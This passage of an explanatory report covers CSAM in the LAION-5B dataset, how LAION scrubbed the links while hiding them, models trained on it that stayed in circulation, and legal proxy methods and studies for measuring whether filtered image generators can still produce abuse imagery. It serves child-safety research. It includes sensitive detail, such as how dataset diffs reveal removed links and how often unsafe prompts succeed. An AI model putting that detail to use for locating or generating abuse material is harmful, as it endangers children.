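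LAION's complaint seems fair, although an earlier warning would have had limited effect. People had been downloading the dataset for well over a year before Thiel's team began work, and LAION could not have recalled those copies. The two sides cooperated afterwards. Thiel sent LAION information about his matches in February 2024 and a longer list of hashes in April.

### Deleting links without revealing them

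LAION could take its dataset down in a day but needed eight months to publish a cleaned version. Part of the difficulty is specific to datasets made of links. Developers usually store these datasets in Git, which records every change to a file. If LAION had deleted only the illegal links, the public change log would have listed exactly those links. Thiel told Hendrix that readers would then have had the addresses of "a couple of thousand images of CSAM".

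Even if the log were deleted, anyone with an old copy of the dataset could still find the removed entries by comparing it with the new one. 404 Media described the result of such a comparison as a "roadmap" for someone determined to see the images.

Thiel started the project hoping he could just find and remove the illegal links. By the end, he thought that anyone who wanted to keep using the datasets would have to rebuild them substantially, for example by leaving out all explicit images or all images of children. He told 404 Media that websites should stop offering the existing versions for download, though researchers might have reason to keep some copies.

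LAION took a less drastic approach and hid the illegal links among a much larger number of other deletions. It first removed the 2,236 entries that matched its partners' hashes, along with the links that Human Rights Watch had reported for privacy reasons. It then made two versions, each with millions of further deletions, and released them as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024.

For the "research" version, LAION deleted entries that had a high automatic score for unsafe content and also contained suspicious keywords recommended by child-protection organisations. This removed 1.121% of the original dataset, or about 65 million entries. For the "research-safe" version, LAION lowered the score threshold to remove most sexual images as well, which brought the total removed to 3.044%, or about 176 million entries.

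Comparing the original with the research version therefore yields a list of 65 million links, about 29,000 for every one that matched a hash. The list doesn't show which ones matched, and many of the links are probably dead. LAION calls the comparison safe to use. The list does narrow the search somewhat, because the deleted entries are more likely than average to be illegal, but it is far safer than a log of the 2,236 matching addresses.

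A laboratory with the old LAION-5B, or with a smaller dataset derived from it, can clean its copy by deleting every entry that doesn't appear in Re-LAION-5B. It doesn't have to download the whole dataset again or learn which of the deleted links were illegal.

This method works only for very large datasets. To hide the nearly 680 images that C3P found in NudeNet as thoroughly as LAION hid the material it removed, the publisher would have had to delete about 20 million other images, far more than the dataset contains.

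Updates are also difficult. Hotlines keep adding links to their lists, but if a later release removed only the newly listed links, anyone could find them by comparing the two releases. To hide them, LAION would have to delete millions of other entries each time.

Re-LAION-5B contains only links from the original, so it can't introduce new illegal ones. Users can check each picture they download against LAION's 2023 hashes. Researchers have to state their affiliation and agree to conditions before they can download either version.

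In 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024), Jenia Jitsev, LAION's scientific lead, limits the claim that the dataset is clean to suspected CSAM that the IWF and C3P knew about. LAION also deleted additional entries with high scores and suspicious text, which probably removed some unlisted abuse images, but nobody has measured how many.

### Copies and models already in circulation

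LAION could delete only the copies it controlled. It urged laboratories to switch to Re-LAION-5B but cannot check whether they did. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* reports that Thorn found what appeared to be a copy of LAION-5B on Hugging Face after LAION had withdrawn the original. Anyone who logged in and confirmed an email address could get it. Hugging Face disabled access after Thorn reported the copy, but copies on private disks are much harder to find.

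The problem also affected derived datasets and earlier versions. LAION also withdrew LAION-400M, an older, smaller dataset. Google told 404 Media that it had used LAION-400M to train the first research version of its image generator Imagen. It never released that version.

Thiel thought most of the harm came from models already trained on the data, and he was particularly concerned about Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway, an AI company, released it in October 2022 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Thiel estimated that people had since made thousands of other models from it. His report recommended that, where feasible, websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safety measures.

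IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) states that Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on CSAM, as did every other model trained on LAION-5B. Stable Diffusion 1.5 very likely did train on CSAM, but probably not on all the illegal images in the dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, its developers first trained it on the English-language part of LAION-5B and later on smaller selections from that part.

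The card's figures imply that the first stage of training processed about 485 million images, roughly a fifth of the English part. LAION found at least 788 matches in the whole English part. If the developers drew images at random and most of the links still worked, the model would have trained on well over 100 of the matched entries in that stage alone. This is a rough estimate, and it doesn't show how much those images affected what the model can generate.

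Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Runway's Hugging Face page on 29 August 2024, one day before LAION released its cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B. IEEE Spectrum reports that people had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the month before that release. David Evan Harris, an AI researcher who co-wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, had asked Runway a few days before the removal why the model was still available. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model. Runway told the Associated Press that the removal was a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer actively maintained. The timing suggests that Harris's question played a part, but Runway has not confirmed it.

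It was also unclear who was responsible for withdrawing the model. A research group in Munich had done the earlier development, Runway had released version 1.5, and Stability AI had paid for the computing power. Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that it had neither released nor maintained that version.

Civitai, another site that hosts models, kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. Its spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that the company didn't know what data the model was trained on, although the model card names the dataset. The spokesperson also said Civitai would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Civitai had signed Thorn's child-safety principles a few months earlier.

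Thorn wants hosting sites to remove models trained on CSAM and to restore them only after someone rebuilds them without it. Removal would make the original models harder to find, but it can't delete the copies people already have. For example, a copy of Runway's deleted page, including the model card, was still public on Hugging Face in August 2026.

Users can also organise to keep models available. In May 2025, Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users downloaded the models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face, and that hundreds of people in a chat group helped find and share those Civitai had already deleted.

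## Measuring a model's ability without making illegal images

Testing directly whether scrubbing limits a model would mean training one model on the original data and another on the scrubbed data, then comparing how often each produces CSAM when prompted. Most researchers would commit a crime if either model produced any, so they have to test something harmless instead and argue that the result carries over to CSAM.

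### A game between a user and a developer

Creţu and colleagues define a model's security through a game, an idea they borrow from cryptography. A user tries to obtain an unwanted image from a developer's model. Each attempt has four steps:

1. The user modifies the model or leaves it as it is.
2. The user supplies a prompt, and the software usually draws the starting noise at random.
3. The model turns the prompt and the noise into an image.
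4. Somebody labels the image, and the user wins if the label matches what they wanted.

The label can be a yes or no, or it can also include details such as image quality. Because of the first step, the same game can describe both open-weight models and closed models, which people can usually only prompt.

Ideally, no user could ever get a secure model to produce the target content. Testing can't establish this because it would require trying every prompt with every possible noise, and the theory of these models is not advanced enough to prove it. The team therefore measures how many attempts a given approach needs to succeed.

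If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The team measures difficulty as the smallest n at which this chance reaches 95%. If r is 25%, ten attempts give a 94.4% chance and eleven give 95.8%, so the difficulty is 11.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
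| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even the last row describes a weak defence, since a computer can generate an image in seconds. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer choose a minimum time, for example 20 years, and require that modifying the model and making all the attempts together take at least that long. If each attempt takes ten seconds and the user doesn't modify the model, 20 years is enough for about 63 million attempts. To meet the 20-year minimum, the success rate would have to be below about one in 21 million.

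Showing that a model meets such a standard would be extremely laborious. By the rule of three, a tester who makes 100 attempts without a success can be 95% confident only that r, the chance of success per attempt, is below about 3%. At 3%, a user would need 99 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A failed search rules out success only for users who make about as many attempts as the tester did.

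The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Real users learn from their failures and can reuse a prompt once they find one that works, so the number of attempts before the first success may be a poor predictor of how many images they can eventually make. Creţu and colleagues add that offenders may share computing costs and not mind waiting for days. They conclude that a low number of attempts shows that a defence is too weak, but a high number may not prove that it is strong enough.

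### Glasses as a proxy

A proxy concept is a harmless combination that researchers test in place of one that is illegal to generate. The US definition of CSAM has two parts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. Creţu and colleagues kept the first and replaced the second with "wearing glasses". They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers think the person is a child. Their definition covers all eyewear, including sunglasses and goggles, and counts fictional children, such as those in drawings, as well as children in photographs.

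The proxy test uses pictures of people in glasses, which show faces and clothed people, so it doesn't cover body poses or images without a face. The researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than a picture of a child in glasses and that a model's ability may differ between the two. They cannot check this without generating CSAM.

Glasses and sexual content also differ in how common they are in training data. Ordinary photo collections include many people in glasses, while a developer may have removed most sexual images from its data. A model trained on such data could easily pass the glasses test and still be unable to draw the sexual half of the illegal combination. The glasses result therefore applies best to models trained on both images of children and adult sexual content.

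The absolute number of attempts is probably the least transferable part of the result. The team's filtered models needed at most 12 attempts for the proxy, but they would need more for explicit scenes if those are harder to draw than glasses. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered models might still hold if filtering makes both tasks harder to a similar degree, but nobody has tested that.

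A more complex proxy could come closer to the real target. But the unfiltered model must be able to draw the proxy, which may require a larger dataset than most academic teams can afford to train on. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) quotes Creţu's call for "better proxies" that reflect what offenders want while keeping the research legal and ethical.

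The team used a different proxy to simulate a perfect filter. No detector finds every child, so a dataset filtered for children always retains some images of them. The researchers chose Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022. The model they tested had been released before then, so they could be confident that its training data contained no pictures of the character. A cartoon cat is a poor substitute for a person, but unlike the glasses proxy, it lets researchers test the effect of complete removal.

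### Human raters

For the glasses test, Creţu and colleagues recruited 1,135 adults through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each rater saw 12 images and rated their confidence that each one showed a child wearing glasses, from −3 (very confident that it did not) to 3 (very confident that it did). All 12 came from the same experiment, so that raters wouldn't judge one model's pictures against another's. At least three people rated each image, with an average of about five raters per image.

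The researchers counted any rating of 1 or more as a success and averaged these results to estimate r. This standard is generous because it counts a slightly confident rating the same as a certain one. A stricter cut-off would have lowered the success rate and raised the number of attempts for every model.

Raters sometimes disagreed, and the team takes this as evidence that whether a picture shows a child is partly subjective. The survey therefore also asked how old the person looked and whether the picture seemed to be a photograph. A filter can change how old or how photographic the results look without changing the share of successes, so a yes-or-no label would miss the change.

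Human raters are slow and expensive, so studies that rely on them are small. The main glasses experiments used 2,400 images. Human rating also raises ethical problems, even when the images are far from being CSAM. Some pictures imitated real child actors, and the team thought it wrong to show these to hired raters without the children's consent, so it relied on five internal raters instead.

### Classifiers and false ability

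Software can label hundreds of thousands of images cheaply, but its mistakes distort the estimate of r, the model's true success rate. If a classifier has recall R and false positive rate f, the measured success rate is Rr + f(1 − r). When the model never produces the target, r is zero and the measured rate is f, so false positives alone can make it seem that the ability survived the scrub.

The best image-only detector that Creţu and colleagues tried on one of their datasets had a recall of 87.9% and a false positive rate of 10.9%. Suppose a researcher used it to compare two models, one that really produces the target in 20% of attempts and one that has lost the ability completely:

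| | Before scrubbing | After scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 20% | 0% |
| Rate the detector reports | 26.3% | 10.9% |
| True number of attempts | 14 | No number is enough |
| Number of attempts the detector implies | 10 | 26 |

In this invented case the scrub worked perfectly, but the researcher would report that it had cut the success rate by only a little more than half and that a user could still succeed within 26 attempts.

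A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula to r = (m − f) / (R − f), where m is the reported rate. This correctly reduces the 10.9% to zero. But the error rates must be measured on pictures like those the model generates, because a detector tested on web photographs may do worse on synthetic faces. The detector may also make more mistakes on one model's output than on the other's. For example, if a filter makes the people in the pictures look older, more of them will fall close to 18, where age is hardest to judge.

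Images that the classifier misses cause the opposite error and make a model look safer than it is. A sensible compromise is to have people label a random sample of the generated images and use those labels to measure the classifier's errors. Researchers can do this for images of glasses but not for CSAM.

### Authorised testers

A body legally permitted to generate CSAM could test for it directly instead of using a proxy, and trained analysts could judge the results. The UK's new testing power, which is not yet operational, would also allow ministers to let such a body possess image generators that offenders have optimised for abuse, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. Researchers could then learn how well results for glasses predict results for CSAM, even if they published only the success rates.

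The main purpose of the scheme described in BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* is to have testers assess models before release. A test of one finished model can show that it produces CSAM, but not whether cleaner training data would have prevented that. Closed services also usually have other safeguards, such as filters that block requests or finished images, and a test through the public interface measures all of them together.

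Counts from such tests can also be misleading. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, a guide from the Tech Coalition, an industry body, notes that a company may find more harmful outputs because it tested more or got better at detecting them. If a company finds 50 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts one year and 200 in 10,000 the next, the count quadruples, but the share of attempts that produce them falls from 5% to 2%. The rates are comparable only if the testers were equally skilled and used the same kinds of request.

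### Unintended images of minors

In *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, a German study presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026, Göller and Steinebach tested six widely used image generators with requests that explicitly specified adults. They then used age estimation models to judge how old the people in the pictures looked.

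The cybersecurity research centre ATHENE (2026) reports on a study of 400,000 synthetic erotic images from six generators. All six produced some people whom software classified as underage, and the share of images classified as showing minors reached 36%. ATHENE warns that in Germany even unintentional possession of such images can be a crime.

This is much closer to the real target than glasses are, because the pictures were sexualised. It also suggests that a model's ability to combine youth and sexual content matters to people who don't want to use it. But the 36% is the top of the range, and it depends on how often the age models misclassify young adults as minors. If they misclassified one adult in ten, a generator that produced only adults would still appear to produce minors 10% of the time.

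The study can't show what scrubbing achieves, and it was not meant to. The six generators differ in design as well as in training data, so a difference in results between two of them could have many causes.

### What a fair test of scrubbing needs

To isolate the effect of scrubbing, researchers need two models trained the same way, except that one never saw the removed data. Creţu and colleagues came close to this by starting their filtered and unfiltered models from the same initial parameters and using the same training algorithm, data ordering and random noise. As a result, the two models often produced pictures with similar clothes, backgrounds and head positions when given the same prompt and starting noise, which made the effect of the filter easy to see.

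Comparing released products provides much weaker evidence. Stable Diffusion 2, for example, was trained on data that excluded the images that scored highest for unsafe content, but it also had a different text encoder and a higher image resolution than version 1. Any of these changes could affect the images it generates.

Even a well-matched pair of models can differ in more than the intended subject. The filter that Creţu and colleagues used removed about 27% of each dataset, but only about 7% of the images in one and 12% in the other showed children, so most of the removed images were false positives. Training a third model after removing the same number of images at random would help show how much of the change came from having less data.

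The glasses experiment also tests a far more drastic step than an ordinary scrub. It removed every picture in which the detector found a child, whereas LAION removed suspected CSAM and left most pictures of children and many sexual images in its research version. The closest harmless equivalent of LAION's scrub would be to remove only pictures of children wearing glasses and keep all other pictures of children or glasses. Running this test for CSAM itself would require training the comparison model on illegal images, which a permit to test finished models might not cover.

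A test of that kind would need far more images than the glasses study used. A few thousand illegal files among billions may change a model's success rate only slightly, if at all. Researchers would need about 150,000 generated images from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.9% by the usual statistical standard. Rating each image five times would take 1.5 million human judgements, so they would probably have to rely on a classifier. Its false positives could easily outnumber the true successes.

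## What removing unsafe images does to a model

Stable Diffusion 2 is probably the best-known attempt to limit an image generator by cleaning its training data. Its developers left out images that an automatic filter scored high for unsafe content. Creţu and colleagues cite two later studies in which the filtered models still produced sexually explicit pictures.

### Why versions 1 and 2 are hard to compare

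Those studies show that some of the ability survived, but not how much the filter reduced it, because version 2 also differed from version 1 in its text encoder and image resolution.

The two versions also differ in how many training pictures of a celebrity they need before they can draw a recognisable likeness. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated about 371 for version 1.5 and 617 for version 2.1. They suspect the new text encoder caused the difference. The filter could also have contributed, because they counted pictures in all of LAION-5B, including high-scoring ones that version 2.1 never trained on. It is impossible to tell from the finished models which of the two matters more.

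Comparing more models doesn't isolate the effect of removing unsafe images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to 17 open-weight image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. Developers may have become less careful, but newer models also produce more realistic pictures, which could by itself lead a classifier to flag more of them.

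In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues had already blamed unfiltered training data for such output and compiled a set of prompts to measure it. Friedrich's team, which includes Schramowski, tested the link directly by training its own models.

### Seven training sets

The team trained one model design on seven datasets with different amounts of unsafe content. All the images were made by other image generators and came from three public collections. LlavaGuard, a classifier, checked 7.94 million of them and flagged about 96,000, or 1.2%.

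LlavaGuard's definition of unsafe covers nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or drugs, self-harm, cruelty to animals, and disasters. Most pictures of these things are legal, and weapons and drugs alone made up 37.5% of the flagged images. Friedrich and colleagues did not train or test on CSAM, and they warn readers not to treat their results as evidence about illegal content.

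To vary the amount of unsafe content, the team removed the flagged images, repeated them, or drew smaller samples. Each finished model, with 1.2 billion parameters, then generated 10,000 images from 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts that sought unsafe content. LlavaGuard judged the results:

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, with repeats | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
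| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

In the four largest datasets, more unsafe images led to more unsafe output, but the effect levelled off. Raising the share of unsafe images from 5% to 9.6% increased the share of unsafe output by less than one percentage point. Removing the unsafe images did not measurably reduce image quality. A model three times as large gave nearly the same results on the two datasets the team tried.

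The harmless prompts produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time, whatever data the model was trained on. These prompts contained no requests for sexual content, so this result doesn't conflict with Göller and Steinebach's finding that requests for sexualised adults can produce people who look underage.

In Friedrich and colleagues' tests on the 9,000 other prompts, removing unsafe images from the original data lowered the share of unsafe pictures from 22.8% to 18.3%, or by a fifth. By the measure that Creţu and colleagues use, a person trying such prompts at random would need 15 attempts instead of 12 for a 95% chance of an unsafe picture. Friedrich and colleagues report a larger drop, from 28.2% to 18.3%, or about a third, but the 28.2% comes from a dataset in which they had raised the share of unsafe images to 5% by adding repeats.

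Removing the flagged images from the original data reduced nudity the most, from 4.5% of all output to 2.7%. Other sexual content fell from 3.2% to 2.4%. Pictures of weapons or drugs fell by the same 0.8 points, although the training data had contained nearly three times as many of them as of sexual content. The size of a category is therefore a poor guide to how much removing it helps.

### Share, count and repetition

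Two of the datasets contained the same 96,000 unsafe images. When these made up 1.2% of nearly 8 million images, 20.6% of the output was unsafe, compared with 26.2% when they made up 9.6% of 1 million. Cutting the dataset from 8 million images to 1 million while keeping the unsafe share at 1.2% made no statistically significant difference to the output, even though the number of unsafe images fell to an eighth.

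Friedrich and colleagues conclude that unsafe output depends on the proportion of unsafe images in the training data, not their absolute count, except when the dataset is very small. With only 100,000 images, unsafe output rose to 23.5%, possibly because the model had too little variety to learn from.

However, the models with a higher proportion of unsafe images were also trained on each image more often, because every model processed about 25.6 million images, counting repeats, regardless of the size of its dataset. The 8-million-image model was trained on each of the 96,000 unsafe images about three times, and the 1-million-image model about 26 times. The difference in output could be due to the higher proportion or to the extra repetition, since the two always rise together when the amount of training is fixed.

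For a revised version of the paper, the team trained an extra model for twice as long on data with 0.6% unsafe images. This doubled the model's exposure to unsafe images, but its unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the proportion of unsafe images instead added 1.6 points. The result supports the team's conclusion, although it comes from a single run at a single proportion. The revised paper limits the claim to models with the same training budget.

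### The unsafe output that remained

After the team removed every flagged image from the training data, the classifier still labeled 16.6% of the model's output unsafe. Some of those labels could be mistakes, so the team scored the same output with three other classifiers: LlamaGuard-3, ShieldGemma 2 and Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

The four measures of the rate for the model with no flagged training images ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. But on all four, this model had a lower rate than the one trained on the original data, so the benefit of filtering doesn't depend on LlavaGuard's classifications.

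LlavaGuard flagged only 12 of the 1,000 pictures produced from harmless prompts, which also gives some idea of how often it raises false alarms. It may make more mistakes on the other 9,000, where even an acceptable picture is more likely to contain a toy gun or a bare shoulder. Human raters could have checked this, but all the judges were software. The finding that filtering leaves a good deal of unsafe output seems solid, but the 16.6% figure is much less certain.

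The team had also used LlavaGuard to choose which training images to remove, and it could have missed some. They used the other three classifiers to recheck the images LlavaGuard had passed, and at least two of the three flagged 1.0% of those images. In the main experiment, a 1.2% share of unsafe images raised unsafe output by about four points, so a remaining 1% might account for roughly three points. When the team trained a new model only on images that all four classifiers had passed, unsafe output fell by about that much, from 16.6% to 13.6%.

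Some of that fall may be due to chance, because the 0% model's average rate varied between 14.5% and 19.3% when the team retrained it from different random starting points. These figures may also be unreliable, because the published table repeats the same five numbers in its first row and first column, which looks like an error. Either way, missed training images explain only a small part of the remaining output.

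In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the text encoder. They had trained only the denoising network and reused an existing encoder, T5-Gemma, which had learned from other web data and, they argued, brought unsafe associations with it. As evidence, they reported that unsafe output fell from 16.6% to 9.6% when they replaced T5-Gemma with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had retrained to suppress unsafe concepts.

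This evidence is weaker than it looks. SafeCLIP should be compared with ordinary CLIP, which gave 14.7%, so the safety retraining accounts for about five of the seven points. T5-Gemma was trained on text, not images. It can signal to the denoising network that a prompt is about nudity, but the network itself must be able to draw a nude body. An encoder that represents unsafe requests badly would reduce unsafe output regardless of where the network's ability to draw it came from.

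The revised paper argues less strongly for the explanation. The team calculated the average difference between the embeddings of unsafe and harmless prompts, then removed that difference before generating images. If the encoder's unsafe associations lay in that difference, unsafe output should have fallen. Instead, it went from 15.6% to 16.8%, an increase within the margin of error. This rules out only one simple way the encoder could carry such associations, so the encoder may still contribute to unsafe output.

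Friedrich and colleagues also checked whether the synthetic training pictures were responsible. They trained a model on about 1.5 million real web photographs that LlavaGuard had rated safe, and unsafe output rose to 23.1%. They now think the denoising network probably builds unsafe pictures out of things it learned from safe ones, but they reached this view by elimination and did not test it directly.

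Most prompts that still produced unsafe images on the filtered model did so only some of the time. When the team ran 256 of the prompts 16 times each, 57% never produced an unsafe image, only 2% produced one every time, and the other 40% or so sometimes did. A user who repeats a failed prompt may well succeed later.

### Four images in ten million

LAION's 2,236 matches for suspected CSAM make up about four in every ten million entries of LAION-5B. The lowest nonzero share of unsafe images that Friedrich and colleagues tested was 0.6%, about 16,000 times as high. At LAION-5B's rate, a dataset the size of theirs would contain three matches.

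If proportion governs the effect all the way down, removing CSAM alone should barely change what a model can be measured to do. A straight line between the team's results at 0% and 0.6% predicts about one extra unsafe picture in every 600,000. The team also fitted a curve to its seven main results:

q = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

p and q are the percentages of training images and of output that are unsafe. If four in ten million training images are unsafe, the curve predicts about one extra unsafe picture in every 1.6 million generated. A test with 10,000 pictures per model couldn't detect either effect. Both predictions also extrapolate far beyond the data, so they illustrate what the proportion rule would mean and are not estimates for any real model.

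The rarest categories give more direct evidence. Self-harm, criminal planning and disasters together had about 1,600 images in the original dataset, or two in ten thousand. Removing them changed each category's share of the output by less than 0.1 percentage points, and two of the three shares rose slightly. Self-harm, the rarest, had around 200 images. When the team added about 35,000 repeats of these images in the 5% dataset, self-harm pictures rose from 0.2% of the output to 0.8%.

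So a category of unsafe image can be rare enough that removing it makes no detectable difference. Even these rare self-harm images were about 60 times as common in that dataset as matched CSAM was in LAION-5B. This result is the study's best support for expecting that removing only CSAM would change a model little, although 0.2% of 10,000 pictures is only about 20, too few to reveal a modest change.

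Unsafe images' share of the whole dataset may be a poor measure of their effect on a model. The model learns to associate images with words, and a few hundred images among billions could still be most of those paired with an unusual phrase. Their effect would then be large for people who use that phrase but would not show up in an average over thousands of other prompts.

### Learning a face from a few hundred pictures

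Verma and colleagues studied this kind of rare subject using harmless examples. They took four existing models and looked for what they call the imitation threshold, the number of training pictures at which a model begins to produce a recognisable likeness. They tested 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two groups of 400 artists, who had between zero and hundreds of thousands of pictures in the training data.

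For each celebrity or politician, the researchers searched the captions for the name and used face recognition to check that the person was in the picture. Averaged across people and artists, only about 60% of the images with a matching caption showed the right subject. The researchers then generated 1,000 images from prompts containing the name and measured how closely the faces resembled those in the training pictures. They ranked the people by picture count and used a standard algorithm to find where the resemblance jumped. For artists, they compared painting styles instead of faces.

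| Model | Training data | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | English part of LAION-5B | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | English part of LAION-5B | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

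The English part of LAION-5B has about 2.3 billion entries, so 371 pictures is fewer than two in ten million. They are rarer than the suspected CSAM there, for which LAION's recheck found at least 788 matches. Evidently, a subject this rare can still clearly affect a model.

The thresholds also behave more like a count than a proportion. LAION-400M is less than a fifth the size of the English part of LAION-5B. If the threshold were a fixed proportion, the model trained on LAION-400M should have learned a celebrity's face from about 70 pictures, but it needed 626. This makes it risky to apply Friedrich and colleagues' rule to a single rare subject, though it doesn't refute the rule, because the models also differed in design and training.

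The method seems reasonably reliable for faces. Fifteen people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their judgements agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time. Verma and colleagues also further trained an existing model on subjects that were new to it. It needed about 250 pictures, close to the 234 they had estimated for that model.

Some of the exceptions suggest that, for a given number of pictures, a model learns a subject more easily when the captions are consistent and the pictures show little else. One actor was recognisable with apparently only 172 pictures, but the dataset had another 12,177 under a different spelling of her first name. Another celebrity had 706 pictures and the model still drew her badly, probably because she was alone in only six of them. Politicians had lower thresholds than celebrities and appeared alone about twice as often.

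Comparing 788 with 371 therefore doesn't show that the illegal images were enough. The threshold applies to one person under one name. The matched entries in LAION-5B include duplicates and pictures of different children, and their captions may not describe what they show. A model may need far more pictures if their captions don't use consistent words.

The comparison could also be wrong in the other direction. A model that learns a celebrity's face from 371 pictures has already learned how to draw faces from millions of others, so those 371 mainly connect a name to a particular set of features. A model may likewise have learned most of what it needs to produce CSAM from legal pictures. A small number of illegal ones might then supply a missing connection, or they might add nothing because the model could already combine what it had learned.

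Neither study shows which of these possibilities is correct. Friedrich and colleagues controlled the training data but measured broad categories at concentrations much higher than CSAM's. Verma and colleagues studied subjects as rare as CSAM, but they did not control the data, and they measured likenesses of individuals rather than the ability to draw a type of scene. A direct test would require training web-scale models on datasets that differ only in how many pictures they contain of one harmless subject. Verma and colleagues estimate that finding a threshold this way could cost about $10 million.

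## How models combine concepts learned from legal images

The better image models are at combining concepts they have seen only separately, such as children and adult sexual content, the less a developer gains by removing only CSAM. Researchers have studied this ability with coloured shapes, digits and everyday objects.

### A blue circle

Suppose a model learns from captioned pictures of red circles and blue squares, and somebody then asks it for a blue circle. Everything blue in the training pictures was also square, so "blue" could refer to either the colour or the shape. The model may draw a blue circle if it has tied the word to the colour, or a square if it has tied it to the shape.

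Adding red squares to the training data changes this:

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | In the training data | In the training data |
| Blue | Never shown | In the training data |

In a simple case of compositional generalization, a model trained on pictures of red squares, blue squares and red circles can apply "blue" to a circle, even though none of those pictures showed a blue circle. It can learn colour and shape separately because the red and blue squares differ only in colour, and the red squares and red circles differ only in shape.

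### Why the ability can appear suddenly

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, ran a version of this experiment with three properties. They drew 5,000 pictures of single objects and trained a small image generator on them. Each object was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which allows eight combinations. The training set included only four of these, the large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one property. The model received a short code for the three properties instead of a caption, so that a poor text encoder couldn't cause any failures.

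Three of the four combinations the model never saw differed from the nearest training example in one property, and the fourth, the small blue triangle, differed in two. After every pass through the training data, the team generated new pictures and used simple classifiers to identify their shape, size and colour.

The model learned the training combinations first, then the three that differed from a training combination in one property, and the small blue triangle last. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth pass. Most objects stayed red until about the tenth, because red dominated the training data. Blue versions of the nearer combinations appeared around the twentieth pass, and the small blue triangle appeared abruptly around the fortieth. Adding background colour as a fourth property did not change the order.

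The overall score jumps because it is the product of the scores for shape, size and colour. The scores are multiplied because a picture counts as a small blue triangle only if all three properties are right. If shape and size each score 95% and colour scores 10%, the product is 9%. Raising the colour score alone to 95% raises the product to 86%.

Okawa and colleagues also describe this mathematically. Suppose a task needs n separate skills, and at each step of training a model has a probability p of acquiring each skill it still lacks. The chance that it has one particular skill after t steps is 1 − (1 − p)^t, so the chance that it has all n is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. If p is 10% and the task needs three skills, the model has a 41% chance of having a given skill after five steps but only a 7% chance of having all three. After 20 steps, the chances are 88% and 68%.

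The waiting time grows slowly as tasks get more complex. With the same p, reaching a 90% chance takes 22 steps for one skill, 32 for three and 44 for ten. Real skills are unlikely to be this independent, and models can forget them. But if this account is roughly right, a developer who finds that a half-trained model can't draw some unwanted combination has learned very little about whether the finished model can.

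The team also built a training set in which the only small objects were blue triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. The problem is the same as with the red circles and blue squares, because nothing in the data separated "small" from "triangle". Stable Diffusion 2.1 seems to have a similar difficulty with pandas. It could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when the team asked for a panda in a new colour, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead. They suspect its training data had no pandas in different colours.

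### When models succeed and fail

More recent experiments measure how much variety a model needs. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained models from scratch on simple drawn objects, showed them only some of the possible combinations of two properties, and tested them on the rest. The table gives the accuracy on combinations the models had not seen:

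| Properties combined | Property scored | 25% of combinations seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Colour and number of objects | Number | 38% | 38% | 97% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 6% | 74% | 100% |
| Shape and number of objects | Shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

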